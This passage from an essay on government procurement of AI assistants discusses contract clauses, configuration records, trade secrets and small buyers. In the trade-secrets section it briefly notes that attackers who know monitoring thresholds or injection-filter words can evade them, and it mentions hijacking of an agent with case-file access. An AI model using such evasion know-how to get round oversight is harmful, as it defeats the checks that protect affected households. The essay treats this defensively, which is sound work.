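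Another EU clause requires the supplier to keep automatic logs for the whole contract and then hand them over. That makes sense for action logs, but if the parties also treat trace summaries as logs, a five-year contract would extend the agency's 180-day limit on sensitive text to five years. The contract should therefore define action logs and trace summaries separately.

The EU and Australian documents can also require a vendor to explain individual outputs. A summary of the reasoning trace should not satisfy that duty, so the buyer should require the vendor to provide the action log, the source documents and the means to rerun the case.

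These high-risk clauses will not apply to most purchases. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for AI that is not high-risk. Before the AI Act was final, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to use the light clauses (*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*). A short list of fields for every buyer may therefore affect more contracts than a thorough one for high-risk systems.

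### Fix the settings or pay for results?

Many purchasing specialists would object to specifying an effort level in a contract. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* tells governments to "Buy outcomes, not features", for example by setting a target of cutting documentation time by 40% rather than requiring voice-to-text software. It also advises against naming particular models and criticises contracts that lock specifications at signing. Procurement guidance announced by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) also favours outcomes over a single technical solution, but the notes in the agency's contract template tell buyers to be "as prescriptive as possible" about AI requirements.

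Paying for results has advantages. The integrator knows the model better than the agency does, and the best setting changes with each release. Claude Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort level on one programming test, so a contract that required high effort on an older model could delay a better and cheaper replacement. Paying for results also makes the vendor responsible for choosing the setting.

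It works only if the buyer can see the results. The agency learns of a wrong recommendation when a household appeals or when its own staff check the case, and many households never appeal. Suppose the contract charges the integrator for each error the agency finds. Lowering effort stops paying only if

charge per error found × share of errors found × extra errors > saving.

In the earlier example, low effort saved the integrator $25,000 a year and caused 5,000 extra errors, a saving of $5 per error. To outweigh that saving, the charge per error found, multiplied by the share of errors found, must exceed $5. If the agency finds one error in ten, the charge must be more than $50; if it finds one in 50, more than $250. A small integrator may refuse such terms, and the charge doesn't help the 49 out of every 50 affected households whose errors nobody found.

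The chosen result can also create a bad incentive. A target of 40% less time per case would reward the integrator for lowering the model's reasoning effort, because answers would arrive sooner. The Partnership asks for human oversight and for bias checks where AI affects eligibility, so it does not recommend judging a benefits assistant on speed alone. Even a good accuracy target would miss some harms, because an assistant that can open all 30,000 files may produce excellent results until someone hijacks it.

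Fixing settings solves that problem because the agency can enforce a setting without first proving harm. But a buyer who dictates settings takes on some responsibility for them. An optional clause in the Australian template releases the seller from its fairness duties to the extent that the buyer caused the breach, and a drafting note gives the buyer's choice of model parameters as an example of shared responsibility. If the agency insisted on high effort against the integrator's advice and errors rose, the integrator could make a similar argument about accuracy.

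The remaining option is to require disclosure without prescribing anything. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, has tried something close to this. Vendors answer 23 open questions about their systems on its FactSheet, and the coalition publishes many of the answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who write or use them.

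Vendors described the purpose of their products fairly well, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score. But 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that many vendors saw a marketing opportunity where agencies wanted evidence.

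These findings are evidence against relying on disclosure alone, but weaker evidence against using a configuration record. The FactSheet is voluntary and has free-text answers, which vendors can use to promote their products. An entry such as "Effort: high" gives them little opportunity to do that, and the agency can check it against the logs. Many vendors also could not answer questions about training data because another company had built the model, but an integrator always knows which effort value and tool permissions it sends.

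The best contract would fix tool permissions, approval steps and access to traces, because software can enforce them and a single breach can do lasting harm. It would set a tested range for reasoning effort and a maximum error rate, and let the integrator propose a new range whenever a new test supports it. Disclosure and notice of changes are usually enough for the prompt and safeguards, because the integrator has to adjust them often. A low-risk buyer could drop the effort range and pay for results.

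### Trade secrets and attackers

Vendors' worries about secrecy are partly justified. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a government may reach a competitor through a public records request. They regarded their prompts, fine-tuning methods and internal rules of thumb as the core of their business. An integrator that uses the same model as its rivals may have little else to protect.

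Most of the record reveals nothing confidential. A competitor learns almost nothing from knowing that an assistant runs at high effort and needs approval to send letters. The prompt and any special filters can go in a confidential annex, with only their version numbers and fingerprints in the main record. TAIRC recommends such annexes, along with controlled test environments, independent assessors and narrow audit rights. It argues that a vendor claiming secrecy should still disclose the information, but in a different way.

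Labeling a prompt confidential may not keep it secret. Australia's template lets the buyer disclose a seller's confidential information to the responsible minister, in response to a request from parliament, or where the law requires it. An optional EU clause lets the public body publish the technical documentation and instructions for use. If a prompt is valuable, it is safer for the agency's reviewer to read it on the vendor's system and keep only the fingerprint and a signed note. The agency's lawyers should check that public records law allows this.

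Some details would also help an attacker. Someone who knows that three refused requests cause an alert can stop after two, and a dishonest claimant who knows which words the injection filter catches can avoid them. Those details belong in the annex. The public version can list the tools, the approval rules and the kinds of safeguard without giving thresholds.

Secrecy should not be the main defence, however, since the attacks in CAISI's hijacking test also worked in unfamiliar settings. A control is weak if publishing it would defeat it. A rule that the letter service rejects anything without a caseworker's approval still works when everyone knows about it.

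### Small suppliers, stale records and weak buyers

The vendors in the FactSheet interviews included a one-person firm, and a long form burdens a firm that size more than it does a large contractor. Law firm Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns Australian agencies that suppliers may pass on the cost of keeping AI records. Testing is likely to cost more than filling in the form. A full test takes 45 hours of reading, which would cost $2,250 at an illustrative $50 an hour. That is under 1% of a $400,000 order for the benefits assistant but 45% of a $5,000 subscription.

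A small, low-risk purchase should therefore need only the short list of fields and the vendor's existing test results. The Open Contracting Partnership also suggests lighter checks for purchases below the threshold for formal bidding, based on standard security documents, service levels and clear prices. TAIRC sensibly adds that a lighter check may go into less depth but should not leave out a whole class of evidence. For the meeting-notes tool, the vendor could cover permissions in one line, which would still tell the buyer whether the tool can send email.

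Sharing documentation and tests would reduce the cost further. Some vendors suggested that the FactSheet offer ready-made answers for common models. A developer could publish the entries for each release, and the integrator could then add its own prompt, tools and effort values. Agencies could also share test designs and completed records. At present they may not be keeping track of their own lessons. TAIRC cites an April 2026 Government Accountability Office review that found four federal agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from 13 AI purchases.

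Buyers should require a machine-readable record, a file with fixed fields that software can write and compare, because a signed PDF can go out of date the day the integrator edits the prompt. Every hour, the integrator's system could report the live model release, the effort value, the prompt's fingerprint and the tool permissions, and the agency's software could flag any difference from the accepted version. The effort value should come from the requests, because the field in the responses can be out of date.

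Software can list the accounts with access to trace summaries, but it cannot tell whether an investigator emailed one to a colleague. People still need to review the entries that software cannot fill in, perhaps every three months for the benefits assistant and once a year for the notes tool. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management tips* likewise advises buyers to match the frequency of vendor meetings to the size and risk of the contract.

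The hardest problem is bargaining power, because a town with 20 licences cannot rewrite a large developer's standard terms. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, a guide from a contract-software company, reports that suppliers resist requirements to disclose each tool, name their models or give long notice periods. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong or end negotiations, and suggests checking where an off-the-shelf product's standard terms fall short of the buyer's needs.

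A buyer can prepare weaker versions of its terms in case a vendor rejects the first ones. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) pairs its preferred clauses with fallback positions. For a configuration record, the agency might first ask for 30 days' notice and a right to approve changes. If the vendor refuses, the agency could accept notice on the day of the change and a right to leave without penalty. If the vendor also refuses those terms, the agency could fill in what it can from the developer's public documents, its own administrator settings and its own tests, and mark the other fields "unknown".

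The benefits agency is in a stronger position than the town. It buys from an integrator that wants the contract and controls most of the fields, and it can ask for the record while several firms are still competing. Buyers could also ask for the configuration record jointly. Hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet, despite its obvious weaknesses, because many governments asked for the same document. Law firm partners Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to adopt parts of Australia's clauses even though the clauses are not mandatory.

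The tone of the request may matter too. One public official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor gave an honest, imperfect answer because it knew the questions were not a trap. An agency could treat the first draft of the record as open to discussion, let the integrator write "not tested" without losing the bid, and make the entries binding only at signing.

Some missing disclosures should still limit what the agency buys. If the integrator will not state which effort levels the assistant can use, the agency should not let the assistant recommend ending a household's benefits. If the integrator will not list the assistant's tool permissions, the agency should not connect it to case files. The agency could still use the assistant to find pages in the policy manual, where a caseworker can immediately see whether the answer is right.
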